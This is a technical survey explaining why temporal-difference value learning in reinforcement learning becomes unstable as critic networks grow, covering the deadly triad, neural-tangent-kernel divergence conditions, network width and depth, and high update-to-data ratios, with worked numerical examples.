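# Why temporal-difference value learning becomes unstable in large networks: low-rank features, dormant neurons and other explanations

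## How a network learns values from its own predictions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Many methods rely on a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a common way to train this function. It moves the prediction at one moment towards the reward that follows plus the prediction at the next moment. When the value function is a neural network, the network therefore learns partly from its own predictions.

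The method has produced agents that play video games and control simulated robots, but it can also become unstable. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. Supervised learning has scaled reliably to very large networks, but value learning has proved hard to scale. The proposed explanations all depend on details of how the network learns.

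### States, rewards and the Q-function

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r and moves to a next state s′. In a video game, the state is what the screen has recently shown, the action is a joystick move and the reward is the change in score. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A good policy produces a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (a number below 1) once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its original value, and a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 100.

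The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew the Q-function of the best possible policy could act perfectly by taking the highest-valued action in every state. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), start from an identity that this best Q-function obeys, the Bellman equation:

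Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

E is the average over the possible rewards and next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. If the best values at the next step are known, the agent should take the action with the largest one, so the value now is the reward plus the discounted value of that action. A similar equation holds for any fixed policy, with the policy's own next action in place of the maximum.

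In a problem with few states, the equation can be used to compute the true values. The procedure starts with any table of values, computes the right-hand side for every entry and writes the results back. Repeating this makes the table converge to the true values. An Atari game has far too many possible screens for a table, so a neural network, called the critic, is used instead. Unlike a table, the critic generalises, so changing its weights to correct the value of one state also shifts the values of others.

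### One update in numbers

The raw material for an update is a transition, the record (s, a, r, s′) of a single step. From it the algorithm computes a target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), using the critic's own estimate for the next state. Building a target out of an estimate in this way is bootstrapping. The gap between the target and the current estimate Q(s, a) is the TD error, and the training loss is its square, averaged over a batch of transitions:

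loss = ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the critic estimates the value of the current state at 8 and the next state at 10. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so the TD error is 2.9 and the squared error is 8.41. The update raises the current estimate towards 10.9. If the estimates were stored in a table and the step size were 0.1, it would rise from 8 to 8.29.

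During this step the algorithm treats 10.9 as a constant, although most of it came from the critic and the update can change it. A critic with only two weights shows this. It computes each value as a weighted sum of two numbers that describe the state and action: (1, 0) for the current pair and (1, 0.5) for the next one. With weights (8, 4) the estimates are 8 and 10, as before. The usual step raises the first weight to 8.29, which raises the current estimate to 8.29 and the next-state estimate to 10.29. A fresh target would then be about 11.19. The TD error is still 2.90 to two decimals, because the target rose almost as much as the estimate.

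An alternative step differentiates the squared error in full, including the target. In the same example, it barely changes the current estimate (to 8.003) and closes the gap mainly by lowering the next-state estimate to 9.93. This is true descent on a single function of the weights, but it lets the earlier estimate lower the later one, which is closer to the rewards and usually better informed. Practitioners prefer the usual step because it tends to learn much faster. However, the usual step does not follow the gradient of any fixed loss, so even very small steps may not reduce the error. Mnih and colleagues accordingly describe training as minimising a sequence of loss functions, one per iteration. If the target keeps rising faster than the estimate, the values diverge.

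### Labels, returns and bootstrapped targets

In supervised learning, the labels exist before training starts and do not change as the network learns. Reinforcement learning has a near equivalent in the Monte Carlo return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed a state until the episode ended. This target does not depend on any prediction, so for a fixed policy, fitting a critic to Monte Carlo returns is ordinary regression on noisy labels.

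A return can be quite noisy because it includes the randomness of every later step, and the agent can't compute it until the episode ends. A bootstrapped target is available after one step and includes only that step's randomness, but it also includes any error in the critic's estimate of the next state's value.

A return also depends on the policy that produced it, so if the agent has since improved, the return from an old episode measures how well it used to play. Statistical corrections exist, but for a 100-step episode they can require multiplying 100 probability ratios, and the product varies widely. The one-step target avoids this problem because, given the state and action, the reward and next state depend on the environment and not on the agent's policy. Only the next action a′ depends on the policy, and the algorithm chooses it again each time it computes the target. A transition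 from a poor early policy can therefore help estimate the values of a much better later one. Learning about one policy from data produced by another is called off-policy learning.

### Reusing old data

The main reason to accept the drawbacks of bootstrapping is that it lets an off-policy agent keep its transitions and learn from them repeatedly. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) points out that popular on-policy algorithms such as PPO need new samples for each gradient step, and that even relatively simple tasks can take millions of steps of data collection. On a physical robot, each of those steps takes time and wears out the hardware.

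The agent stores its past transitions in a replay buffer. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and drew random batches of 32 transitions for each update. Reusing transitions reduces the amount of new data needed, and drawing them at random breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive steps. The buffer also damps a feedback loop. If the critic starts to assign the highest value to moving left, new data come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen, and the buffer dilutes them with older experience.

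The update-to-data ratio, the number of gradient updates per environment step, measures how heavily an agent reuses the data in its buffer. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual figure for DQN on Atari as one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. With batches of 32, each transition appears in about eight updates on average. Raising the ratio is the obvious way to learn more from the same experience, but several of the documented failures appear when researchers try it.

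In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and never acts while it learns. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) notes that diverse, mediocre data cost much less to collect than expert demonstrations. An online agent that overrates an action will eventually try it, and the lower-than-expected reward corrects the estimate. An offline agent can't correct its estimates this way, so offline algorithms add other safeguards against overestimation. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), for instance, adds a term to the loss that pushes down the values of actions in general and pushes up those of the actions in the dataset.

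Both kinds of agent usually compute their targets with a target network, a delayed copy of the critic. In the two-weight example, the copy would still put the next state at 10 after the update, so the target would stay at 10.9 and the TD error would fall from 2.9 to 2.61, as it should. The copy must eventually be updated too, so the target network delays the feedback from estimate to target but doesn't remove it. Some agents overwrite the copy at intervals, say every 1,000 updates, while others move each of its weights a small fraction of the way towards the critic's after every update. Haarnoja and colleagues used a fraction of 0.005, at which the copy takes about 140 updates to cover half of any change. In their tests, large fractions could make training unstable and small ones made it slow.

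### DQN and actor-critic agents

The agents in this literature come in two main designs. One, DQN, suits problems with few possible actions. Its network takes in the last four frames of the game and has one output per action (between 4 and 18 in the first experiments), so one pass through the network gives the value of every action, and comparing them gives the maximum. To keep exploring, the agent sometimes takes a random action.

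A simulated humanoid with 21 continuous controls has no such list, and searching for the best action at every step would be slow. Actor-critic agents instead train a second network, the actor, to output actions that the critic rates highly. The critic takes both the state and the action as input and returns one value. The best-known example is soft actor-critic (SAC), by Haarnoja and colleagues. It rewards the actor for keeping some randomness in its choices, which helps exploration. It also trains two Q-functions and uses the lower of their two estimates, because an actor trained to produce high-value actions will otherwise find the ones that the critic overrates. In the original version, the targets come from a delayed copy of another network, which estimates the value of the state alone, but the update works the same way.

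SAC learned considerably faster than PPO on the harder control tasks in the SAC paper. DDPG, an older off-policy actor-critic, made no progress on three of them, which suggests that the combination of replay, bootstrapping and neural networks can be fragile.

### Features

It helps to split the critic into two parts. Everything up to the last hidden layer turns a state and action into a list of numbers, the features φ(s, a). A final linear layer, with weights w, turns the features into a value:

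Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

In the two-weight example, the features were (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and w was (8, 4). A real critic learns the features and w at the same time and has many more features; the DQN agents that Kumar and colleagues studied on Atari had 512. In a DQN, the features describe only the state, and each action has its own w. If only w changes, an update at one state-action pair changes the estimate at another in proportion to the dot product of their features. Two pairs with nearly identical features get nearly identical values whatever w is.

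To study the features, researchers stack them into a matrix, with one row for each state-action pair in a batch. The singular values of this matrix measure how strongly the features extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the effective rank is the number of directions along which they extend significantly. This report also uses two terms from general deep learning. Implicit regularisation is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions among the many that fit the data, even though the loss contains no term that favours them. Layer normalisation rescales the activations in a layer, separately for each input, to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, usually followed by a learned scale and shift.

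### Test beds and scores

Most of the evidence comes from a few families of simulated tasks. One of these, called Atari, is a collection of more than 50 games for the Atari 2600 console. In the standard test, the agent plays for 200 million frames. The Atari 100k version limits it to 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Researchers usually rescale scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1.

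MuJoCo is a physics engine for simulating jointed bodies. Its early tasks, from the Gym collection, are scored on different scales, so their averages are hard to interpret. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) gives this as one reason for the *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), which runs on the same engine but keeps every score between 0 and 1,000. The suite's tasks range from 3 observed numbers and 1 control to 223 observed numbers and 38 controls. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes the humanoid and dog tasks as hard. The suite was still a standard choice when *V-Simba* (2026) tested agents on 18 of its tasks.

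OGBench is a newer offline benchmark with 85 datasets covering walking, object manipulation and drawing. Its longest task, steering a humanoid through a maze, takes at least about 3,000 steps, compared with about 400 for the ant maze in the older D4RL benchmark. Park and colleagues designed OGBench for agents that can reach any goal they are given. In a variant, each task has one fixed goal with a reward attached, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses 50 of these tasks as its standard set.

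Scores vary widely from run to run, and each run takes a lot of computation, so papers often report only three to ten runs per task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends summarising scores with the interquartile mean, which pools the normalised scores of all runs on all tasks, drops the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest. With five runs on each of 26 games, that is the mean of the middle 65 of 130 scores. One game can dominate a plain mean (two agents scored more than 50 times the human level on *James Bond*), and a median would not change if nearly half the games scored zero. The choice of summary matters less than the number of runs. When Agarwal and colleagues ran five Atari 100k algorithms 100 times each, they found that median scores stabilised only with 50 to 100 runs. On the DeepMind Control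 tasks, most of the algorithms they re-examined did not consistently rank above the algorithms they had been reported to beat. A gain of a few per cent from five runs is therefore weak evidence for any explanation of why a critic fails.

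## What happens when a value network is made larger

Whether a larger critic learns better or worse depends partly on how it is made larger. Researchers have added units to layers, added more layers, used a stronger encoder (the part that turns an image into numbers), and built critics as transformers, the architecture behind large language models. All of these change which functions the critic can represent. Raising the update-to-data ratio instead makes a critic of the same size fit the current data and targets more closely. An experiment that increases both the critic's size and this ratio can't show which one made learning worse.

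### Wider layers

Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL*, kept the ratio at the standard 0.25 and widened only the last hidden layer, which produces the features. They tested DQN and Rainbow, which combines DQN with several later improvements. Both processed the screen with the Impala encoder, a convolutional network with residual connections (shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, so that gradients can bypass the block). On 20 Atari games, with five runs of 200 million steps per game, making the layer eight times as wide cut Rainbow's interquartile mean score by about 40 per cent and also lowered DQN's score.

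When the same number of extra parameters went into a set of parallel sub-networks, or experts, instead of a wider layer, Rainbow's score rose by about 20 per cent as the number of experts grew from one to eight. Earlier studies had also found large gains from replacing DQN's original convolutional layers with the Impala encoder, which is why Obando-Ceron and colleagues chose it. But Impala differs from those layers in design as well as size, so the gains do not show that a bigger encoder is better in itself.

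Widening a layer also changes how far each update moves the estimates. The two-weight critic from the previous section has features (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) and weights (8, 4). Suppose each feature is copied eight times and the weights are divided by eight, which keeps the estimates at 8 and 10. With the same step size of 0.1, one update now raises the current estimate by 2.32 instead of 0.29, because eight weights each contribute 0.29. The next-state estimate also rises by 2.32. Adam, the most common optimiser, rescales each weight's step but does not remove this effect, since every added weight still takes a step. If researchers widen a critic and keep the old learning rate, some of the decline may come from these larger changes in the estimates.

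### More layers

The evidence on depth goes back to Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger's *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* (2021). They studied agents that learn to control simulated bodies from images. They enlarged only the heads, the parts of the actor and critic that come after the shared encoder, and kept the training settings that other researchers had chosen for small heads. In a SAC-based agent, they increased the heads from two hidden layers to four and trained on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten runs per task. Performance improved on some tasks and got worse on many.

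They then tried heads with the two features that had made very deep networks trainable in supervised learning, residual connections and layer normalisation. The critic had four such blocks and the actor two. This often lowered the scores, sometimes drastically. In a second agent, based on DDPG, the larger heads failed on all five tasks tested. These are the mean scores out of 1,000:

| Task | Small heads | Large heads | Large heads with spectral normalisation |
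|---|---|---|---|
| Cup catch | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walker walk | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Cartpole (sparse reward) | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Hopper stand | 404 | 3 | 797 |
| Reacher easy | 756 | 77 | 802 |

On one task, cartpole swing-up, Bjorck and colleagues tested whether a large critic was overfitting. If it had memorised the few transitions available early in training, its loss on the replay buffer should have been low. Instead, the loss started at about the same level as a small critic's and then grew dramatically, while the gradients became larger and spiked. At least on that task, this suggests unstable training rather than simple memorisation of the targets.

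Their own explanation is that the actor learns from gradients that pass through the critic, and these can grow as layers are added. In a plain stack of layers, each layer can amplify a gradient by up to the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and the factors multiply. Four layers that each double the gradient amplify it 16 times, and eight layers 256 times. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which limits the factor to about 1. With this change, the large heads did as well as the small ones or better, as the last column of the table shows.

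This is good evidence that the large heads were trainable, but it is less clear which network caused the problem, because Bjorck and colleagues enlarged and normalised the actor and the critic together. Gradients through the critic can't explain the Atari declines, because DQN and Rainbow have no separate actor.

### Transformers and fixed datasets

An online agent with a bad critic also collects bad data, so a small initial problem can grow. Offline experiments remove this feedback loop. In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.4, 1, 7 and 26 million parameters on 25 OGBench tasks, running each task three times. In these tasks, a robot arm moves cubes, solves button puzzles and handles everyday objects. The existing methods they tested included ordinary feedforward critics and transformers, and the performance of these methods fell by an average of 10.6 per cent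 from the smallest critic to the largest.

Performance fell most with a plain transformer critic, which takes each number in the state and action as a separate input token. On five tasks with two cubes, its average success rate dropped from 46 per cent at the smallest size to 6 per cent at the largest. Each task had only three runs, but a drop this large across five tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. The largest critic's value estimates also changed abruptly between neighbouring inputs, whereas the smallest critic's were smooth. On some other tasks, the same design improved up to 7 million parameters and got worse at 26 million.

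A larger transformer can still work in this setting. When Dong and colleagues added a loss term that stops the transformer from attending to only a few of its inputs, the largest size performed 43 per cent better than the smallest.

### Enlarging one network at a time

*Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of enlarging the critic. It uses MR.Q, an agent with three networks that have different training signals. The encoder learns to predict rewards, next states and the end of the episode, the critic learns by TD, and the actor learns from the critic's values. Ma and colleagues enlarged each network separately, by factors of three and five in both width and depth, on two of the hardest DeepMind Control tasks (a running dog and a running humanoid), with eight runs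 each.

At the default size, six critic architectures performed about equally well. At larger sizes, up to 139 million parameters, the four without residual connections collapsed. The two with residual connections performed better, but still didn't make full use of their size under conventional training. By contrast, an encoder with residual connections, layer normalisation and a smoother activation function kept improving as it grew, up to the largest size tested.

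The comparison suggests that the training signal matters, since the encoder and critic belonged to the same agent and faced the same tasks. But bootstrapping may not be the only problem, because encoders without layer normalisation failed even at the default size, although they were not learning values. A good architecture may only delay the decline in performance. Performance still fell when Ma and colleagues enlarged SAC and DDPG agents built on SimBa, a residual and normalised design intended for large networks.

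### Exploding values, late declines and plateaus

A low final score can result from different problems in training. In value divergence, the estimates grow far beyond any return the agent could obtain. In a late decline, the agent learns to perform well and then gets worse. In a plateau, the score stops rising too early, or never rises at all, as happened to the large network on cartpole swing-up. One run can have more than one of these problems, and a comparison of final scores, such as the 40 per cent fall for Rainbow, does not show which ones occurred.

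Value divergence and poor scores are easy to confuse. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) measured both in variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99. A reward of 1 at every step would then give a return of 100, so any estimate with an absolute value above 100 was unrealistic. They trained networks of four sizes, with 64 to 512 features and convolutional layers that grew accordingly, under 336 combinations of settings, with three runs of each.

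Basic Q-learning, which has no target network, produced unrealistic values in 53 per cent of runs with small networks and 67 per cent of runs with larger ones. Double Q-learning, in which the critic picks the next action and the target network estimates its value, did so in about 10 per cent of runs at every size. In many runs the estimates passed a million and later returned to plausible levels, but none grew without limit.

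Larger networks' value estimates diverged more often under one update rule, but the two largest sizes still got the best scores. Unrealistic values went with poor scores overall, though some runs with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well. An error that raises all the values equally does not change which action has the highest value.

These results are consistent with the later decline in Rainbow. The largest network had 512 features, the same number as the DQN agents that Kumar and colleagues studied, so even the largest network was only the usual size. The runs were also short, at about 20 million frames, which left little time for a late decline to appear.

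### Where larger networks do better

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) provide the strongest contrary evidence in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*. They chose eight problems small enough to solve exactly, including grid mazes, a pendulum and a car on a hill, so they could compare every estimate with the true value. Their value networks had two hidden layers of 4 to 256 units each. Larger networks earned higher returns, and their final estimates were closer to the true values. Only 0.9 per cent of the experiments diverged, which they defined as the largest estimate exceeding ten times the largest true value.

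Small critics often ended well short of the best solution they could represent, so limited capacity was not their only problem. Fu and colleagues suggest that a bootstrapped critic must be able to represent every intermediate Q-function on the way to the final one. Larger critics also handled moving targets better. Slowing down the targets slightly helped critics with 4 or 16 units per layer, while larger ones generally learned fastest with immediate updates.

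The training procedure helps to explain these results. Fu and colleagues used fitted Q-iteration, which freezes the targets, fits the critic to them as well as it can and only then computes new ones. Let δ be the largest error, over all state-action pairs, that the critic makes in fitting any one round of targets. An error e in the old values adds at most γe to the new targets, so the error after the next round is at most δ + γe. Over many rounds the bound becomes

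δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a fitting error of 0.1 per round can grow into an error of 10 in the final values. A larger critic can fit the targets more closely, which makes δ smaller and the bound tighter. But δ covers every state-action pair, including those missing from the data. In their main test of network size, Fu and colleagues knew the rules of each environment and trained on all pairs. An ordinary agent trains on only a sample of them, and a closer fit to the sample does not guarantee a smaller error elsewhere.

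Full coverage can't explain the whole difference, because larger critics also did better when Fu and colleagues trained on sampled transitions and when they ran SAC on three MuJoCo tasks. The range of sizes probably matters too. Their largest critic on the small problems had about 65,000 weights between its hidden layers, while the smallest critic in the OGBench comparison had 400,000 parameters in total. Size and the number of updates need separate treatment because, in Fu and colleagues' experiments, larger networks raised returns but too many gradient steps per sample lowered them.

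*Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports both outcomes in one small problem. An agent moves left or right along a chain of 15 states and gets a reward for reaching the right end. The critic has two hidden layers of 256 units, as wide as the largest in the 2019 experiments. In one version, all of its 82,176 weights can change. In the most restricted version, the hidden layers keep their random starting weights, and training can only add a rank-one matrix (a column of numbers multiplied by a row) to each layer's weights, which leaves 1,088 trainable numbers.

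Zhuang and colleagues first trained critics by ordinary regression on the true values, drawn evenly from all 30 state-action pairs, and the unrestricted critic was the most accurate. They then used bootstrapped targets and a fixed set of 500 transitions from a random policy to evaluate a policy that always moves right. The most restricted critic now had the lowest error. The network was far too small for its size to explain this reversal. The experiment changed both the targets and the data, so it doesn't show how much of the reversal came from bootstrapping alone.

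A critic can also be too small. In *FERPO* (2026), halving the critic's width from 124 to 62 units cut the mean return on a simulated humanoid robot from 23.04 to 6.29, and a second algorithm's return fell from 22.12 to 4.19. Each width was run only twice, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is large. The size at which performance peaks will therefore depend on the task as well as on the critic.

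### What an explanation must account for

The effect of size also depends on the training loss. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) concludes that extra width has generally helped more than extra depth, and that too much depth can do harm. But it also describes goal-reaching agents, trained with a self-supervised objective, whose performance improved between 2-fold and 50-fold with networks of up to 1,024 layers. Larger networks can also help with TD learning. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) tested whether agents could combine pieces of separate past trajectories to solve new tasks. Larger critics narrowed the gap between training and test performance, whether they were trained by TD or on Monte Carlo returns.

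Size alone therefore does not cause the failure. An explanation has to involve something that gets worse in a larger critic only under some architectures, losses and training settings. It has to apply to Rainbow, which has no separate actor, and to offline agents, whose critics do not affect the data. It also has to be consistent with some large heads failing completely without spectral normalisation, while the same heads match or beat small ones when spectral normalisation limits their weights.

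## Runaway values and the similarity of consecutive states

In the two-weight example, an update raised the critic's target almost as much as its estimate. With slightly different features, the target rises by more than the estimate, so each update enlarges the TD error and the values diverge.

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook calls the three conditions for this divergence the deadly triad: function approximation (a network or other formula in place of a table), bootstrapping and off-policy learning. DQN and SAC combine all three. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, attributes the divergence to bootstrapping's lack of a fixed objective. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, adds that two of the three conditions may be enough to cause instability.

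### A two-state example

In 1997, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published an example with only one weight, w. The critic represents the first state by the number 1 and the second by 2, so its value estimates are w and 2w. The first state always leads to the second, and every reward is zero, so the correct weight is 0.

Suppose that w starts at 1 and the algorithm updates only the first state, with γ = 0.99 and a step size α of 0.1. The target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, which is 0.98 above the estimate, so the update raises w to 1.098. This also raises the second state's value to 2.196 and the next target to about 2.17. The TD error is now 1.08, larger than before. Every further update does the same on a larger scale:

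new w = w + α(γ · 2w − w) = w · (1 + α(2γ − 1))

Here the factor is 1.098, so w grows about 11,500-fold in 100 updates. A smaller step size slows the growth but can't stop it, because the factor exceeds 1 whenever γ is above 0.5.

Updates to the second state would pull w back down. Suppose this state leads back to itself with probability 0.95 and otherwise ends the episode. With the same settings, each update to it multiplies w by about 0.976. An agent that updates states as often as it visits them updates the second state about 20 times for each update to the first, so w shrinks by about a third per episode. If the algorithm instead samples the two states equally often, each pair of updates increases w by about 7 per cent, and the values diverge again because the algorithm bootstraps on the second state without correcting its value often enough.

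Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that a target network only slows the divergence in this example. They also tried a version with a second learnable parameter, u, which is added to both features. The values first rose and then fell to the correct value of zero. As u grows, the ratio of the features 1 + u and 2 + u approaches 1, so the second state's value no longer outgrows the first's. In many of their Atari runs, the values rose and recovered in a similar way.

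### When a single transition diverges

The same calculation works for any critic with fixed features and a linear final layer. An update with TD error δ adds αδφ to the weights, where φ is the feature vector of the current state-action pair. The current estimate rises by αδ φ·φ. If φ′ is the feature vector of the next pair, the target rises by γαδ φ·φ′. The TD error after the update is therefore

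new δ = δ · (1 + α(γ φ·φ′ − φ·φ))

The error grows whenever γ φ·φ′ exceeds φ·φ, as in the two-state example, where these quantities are 1.98 and 1. In the earlier two-weight example, they are 0.99 and 1, so each update multiplies the TD error by 0.999. That critic converges, but halving the error takes about 700 updates.

To meet this condition, φ′ must be more than 1/γ times as long as φ, even if the two feature vectors point in exactly the same direction, because their dot product is at most the product of their lengths. With γ = 0.99, that is only about 1 per cent longer.

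Widening a network by copying every feature eight times multiplies both dot products in the condition by eight, so it can't turn a converging transition into one that runs away. But it also makes each step eight times as large. If α φ·φ becomes too large, the estimate can overshoot its target by more than the original error and then swing back and forth by growing amounts. A lower learning rate prevents this overshooting but not the runaway growth in the two-state example.

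### The same condition for a whole network

In a real critic, all the layers learn, not just the last, so the gradient of an estimate with respect to all the weights replaces the features. The dot product of two such gradients is the neural tangent kernel, k, which measures how far a small update at one state-action pair moves the estimate at another. For a single transition from x to x′, the condition for divergence becomes γ k(x′, x) > k(x, x).

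Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derived the kernel form for all pairs at once. For small steps,

change in Q = α · K · D · (targets − Q)

K is the matrix of kernel values between pairs, D contains each pair's share of the replay buffer, and the targets contain the bootstrapped estimates. The three parts of the triad therefore multiply one another. If K's off-diagonal entries were zero, each estimate would move towards its own target without changing the others, as in tabular learning.

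Achiam and colleagues also found a condition that guarantees convergence when K stays fixed. With γ = 0.99, the influence of all other pairs on a given pair, weighted by their share of the data, must total no more than about 0.5 per cent of that pair's influence on itself. They call the condition extremely restrictive, and an agent can violate it and still learn. It is useful because it shows that the danger is strong generalisation between pairs. The danger grows when the data omit some pairs, because their values then change only through generalisation, and bootstrapping passes any errors on to earlier states.

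Achiam and colleagues measured how the kernel depends on network size, using untrained networks with one to four hidden layers of 32 to 256 units and 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three MuJoCo tasks. Wider networks tended to have larger diagonal entries, so updating a pair moved that pair's estimate further. The update's average effect on other pairs, relative to its effect on the updated pair, rose with depth but had no clear relation to width. This agrees with the evidence that extra layers do more harm than extra units, though the networks were small and untrained.

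They then built an agent, PreQN, that corrects each update for the kernel among the transitions in the batch. It used a single critic, without a target network or an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. With sine activation functions, it learned stably on five MuJoCo tasks and compared well with SAC and TD3, another actor-critic agent. This is good evidence that generalisation between pairs contributes to instability. However, PreQN still diverged occasionally with the more common ReLU activation, which replaces negative inputs with zero. Lowering the learning rate stopped the divergence but reduced performance.

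### Why a critic overrates extreme actions

The kernel condition does not explain why the next pair's gradient would be so large. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, give a reason that applies to ordinary ReLU networks. Far from the training data, such a network becomes approximately linear, so a small change near the data can produce a much larger change far away. For a two-layer network, they calculated that an update at the point (0.1, 0.2) changed the estimate at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as the estimate at (0.1, 0.2).

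In reinforcement learning, the distant point can be an action at the edge of the allowed range. The update raises this action's value more than it raises the recorded action's value, and the actor starts to choose it. The next target then bootstraps from the extreme action, so the target rises faster than the estimate. Yue and colleagues call this loop self-excitation. In their runs with diverging values, the chosen actions moved to the edge of the range and stayed there.

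Once the chosen actions and the direction of the kernel settle, one matrix describes how the TD errors of all the transitions change. With learning rate η and a vector u of TD errors,

new u = (I + ηA) u, where A = γ K(next pairs, data) − K(data, data)

The identity matrix I leaves u unchanged. If A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, some pattern of errors grows with every update. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM. For a single transition, a positive SEEM is the same as the condition above. They varied the discount factor on D4RL tasks, and the estimates eventually passed a million in the runs with a positive SEEM, and only in those.

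The theory also predicts how fast diverging estimates grow, which makes it possible to forecast divergence early. With Adam, the estimates grow in proportion to the number of updates raised to the power of the number of layers. In tests, the values of three-layer critics grew roughly as the cube of the number of updates, as predicted, so doubling the updates multiplied the values by about eight. The same doubling should multiply a five-layer critic's values by 32, so depth can make divergence much faster once it has started.

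Values can diverge even in offline algorithms that keep the policy close to the data or deliberately lower the estimates. Yue and colleagues saw divergence in every algorithm they tested, including some of both kinds, when they kept only 1 per cent of the transitions in D4RL locomotion datasets. With so few transitions, more of the targets depend on state-action pairs that no update corrects directly. Layer normalisation made the critic's generalisation more local and lowered SEEM.

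The kernel analysis leaves out the slowly moving target networks that most agents use. Yue and colleagues say that it does not extend to online learning, where new data keep changing the kernel, and they could not explain why the kernel's direction settles in networks of ordinary width. More generally, *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) states that the usual assumptions of kernel theory are inconsistent with common reinforcement-learning training.

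### How much does network size matter?

In their Atari experiments, van Hasselt and colleagues found that larger networks trained with basic Q-learning produced unrealistic values somewhat more often than smaller ones. They had expected larger networks to diverge less, because a more flexible network might behave more like a table, which can't diverge in this way because it stores every value separately.

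The number of rewards the agents collected before bootstrapping had a greater effect. Basic Q-learning produced unrealistic values in 94 per cent of runs with one-step targets, but in 21 per cent with ten-step targets. Longer targets discount the bootstrapped estimate more, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop, since with a discount of 0.99 the estimate's weight after ten steps is still 0.90. States ten steps apart probably also share fewer features than neighbouring states do.

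Prioritised replay samples transitions with large TD errors more often, which moves the training data further from what the current policy would visit. Stronger prioritisation also raised the share of runs with unrealistic values, from 52 to 77 per cent under basic Q-learning and from 2 to 23 per cent under double Q-learning. These results support the triad as an explanation of divergence, but they suggest that network size is a secondary influence.

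*Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) summarises this and two other early studies as finding that larger networks tend to perform better but are more prone to diverge. A larger critic can therefore perform better overall despite being less stable.

Runaway values also can't explain why Rainbow's score fell when Obando-Ceron and colleagues widened its last hidden layer. Rainbow predicts the probabilities of a fixed set of possible returns, so its estimates can still be wrong, but they can't leave the range that the set covers.

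### Many updates on little data

A network of ordinary size can diverge if it trains long enough on the same data. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, studied this with SAC on a task in which a simulated finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 random transitions, made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates without new data, and then continued with normal training. More initial updates delayed learning and lowered returns.

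An earlier study had attributed this kind of failure to primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience that damages later learning. In these runs, however, the critic failed to fit the early data. Its estimates for those transitions started at a reasonable level and then became enormous, even though rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 meant that no true value could exceed 100. Overfitting should have left the critic accurate on the transitions it had seen.

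Hussing and colleagues suspected that the growth began with actions missing from the data. When they added a term to the actor's loss that kept its actions close to the recorded ones, the values still diverged, but much less. This result, from an online algorithm trained temporarily on a fixed dataset, supports the loop that Yue and colleagues describe.

The optimiser, Adam, may amplify the problem. It keeps a running average of recent gradients and scales each step using a second average, of their squares. This second average rose along with the values. Hussing and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the second average contributes to the divergence, but their main experiments do not separate its effect from that of the growing gradients.

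A change to the critic itself worked better. Before the final layer, the modified critic divided its feature vector by the vector's length, so that every φ had length 1. The final layer's weights had to supply the scale of the values. This stopped the divergence during the initial updates, and the agent began to learn immediately afterwards.

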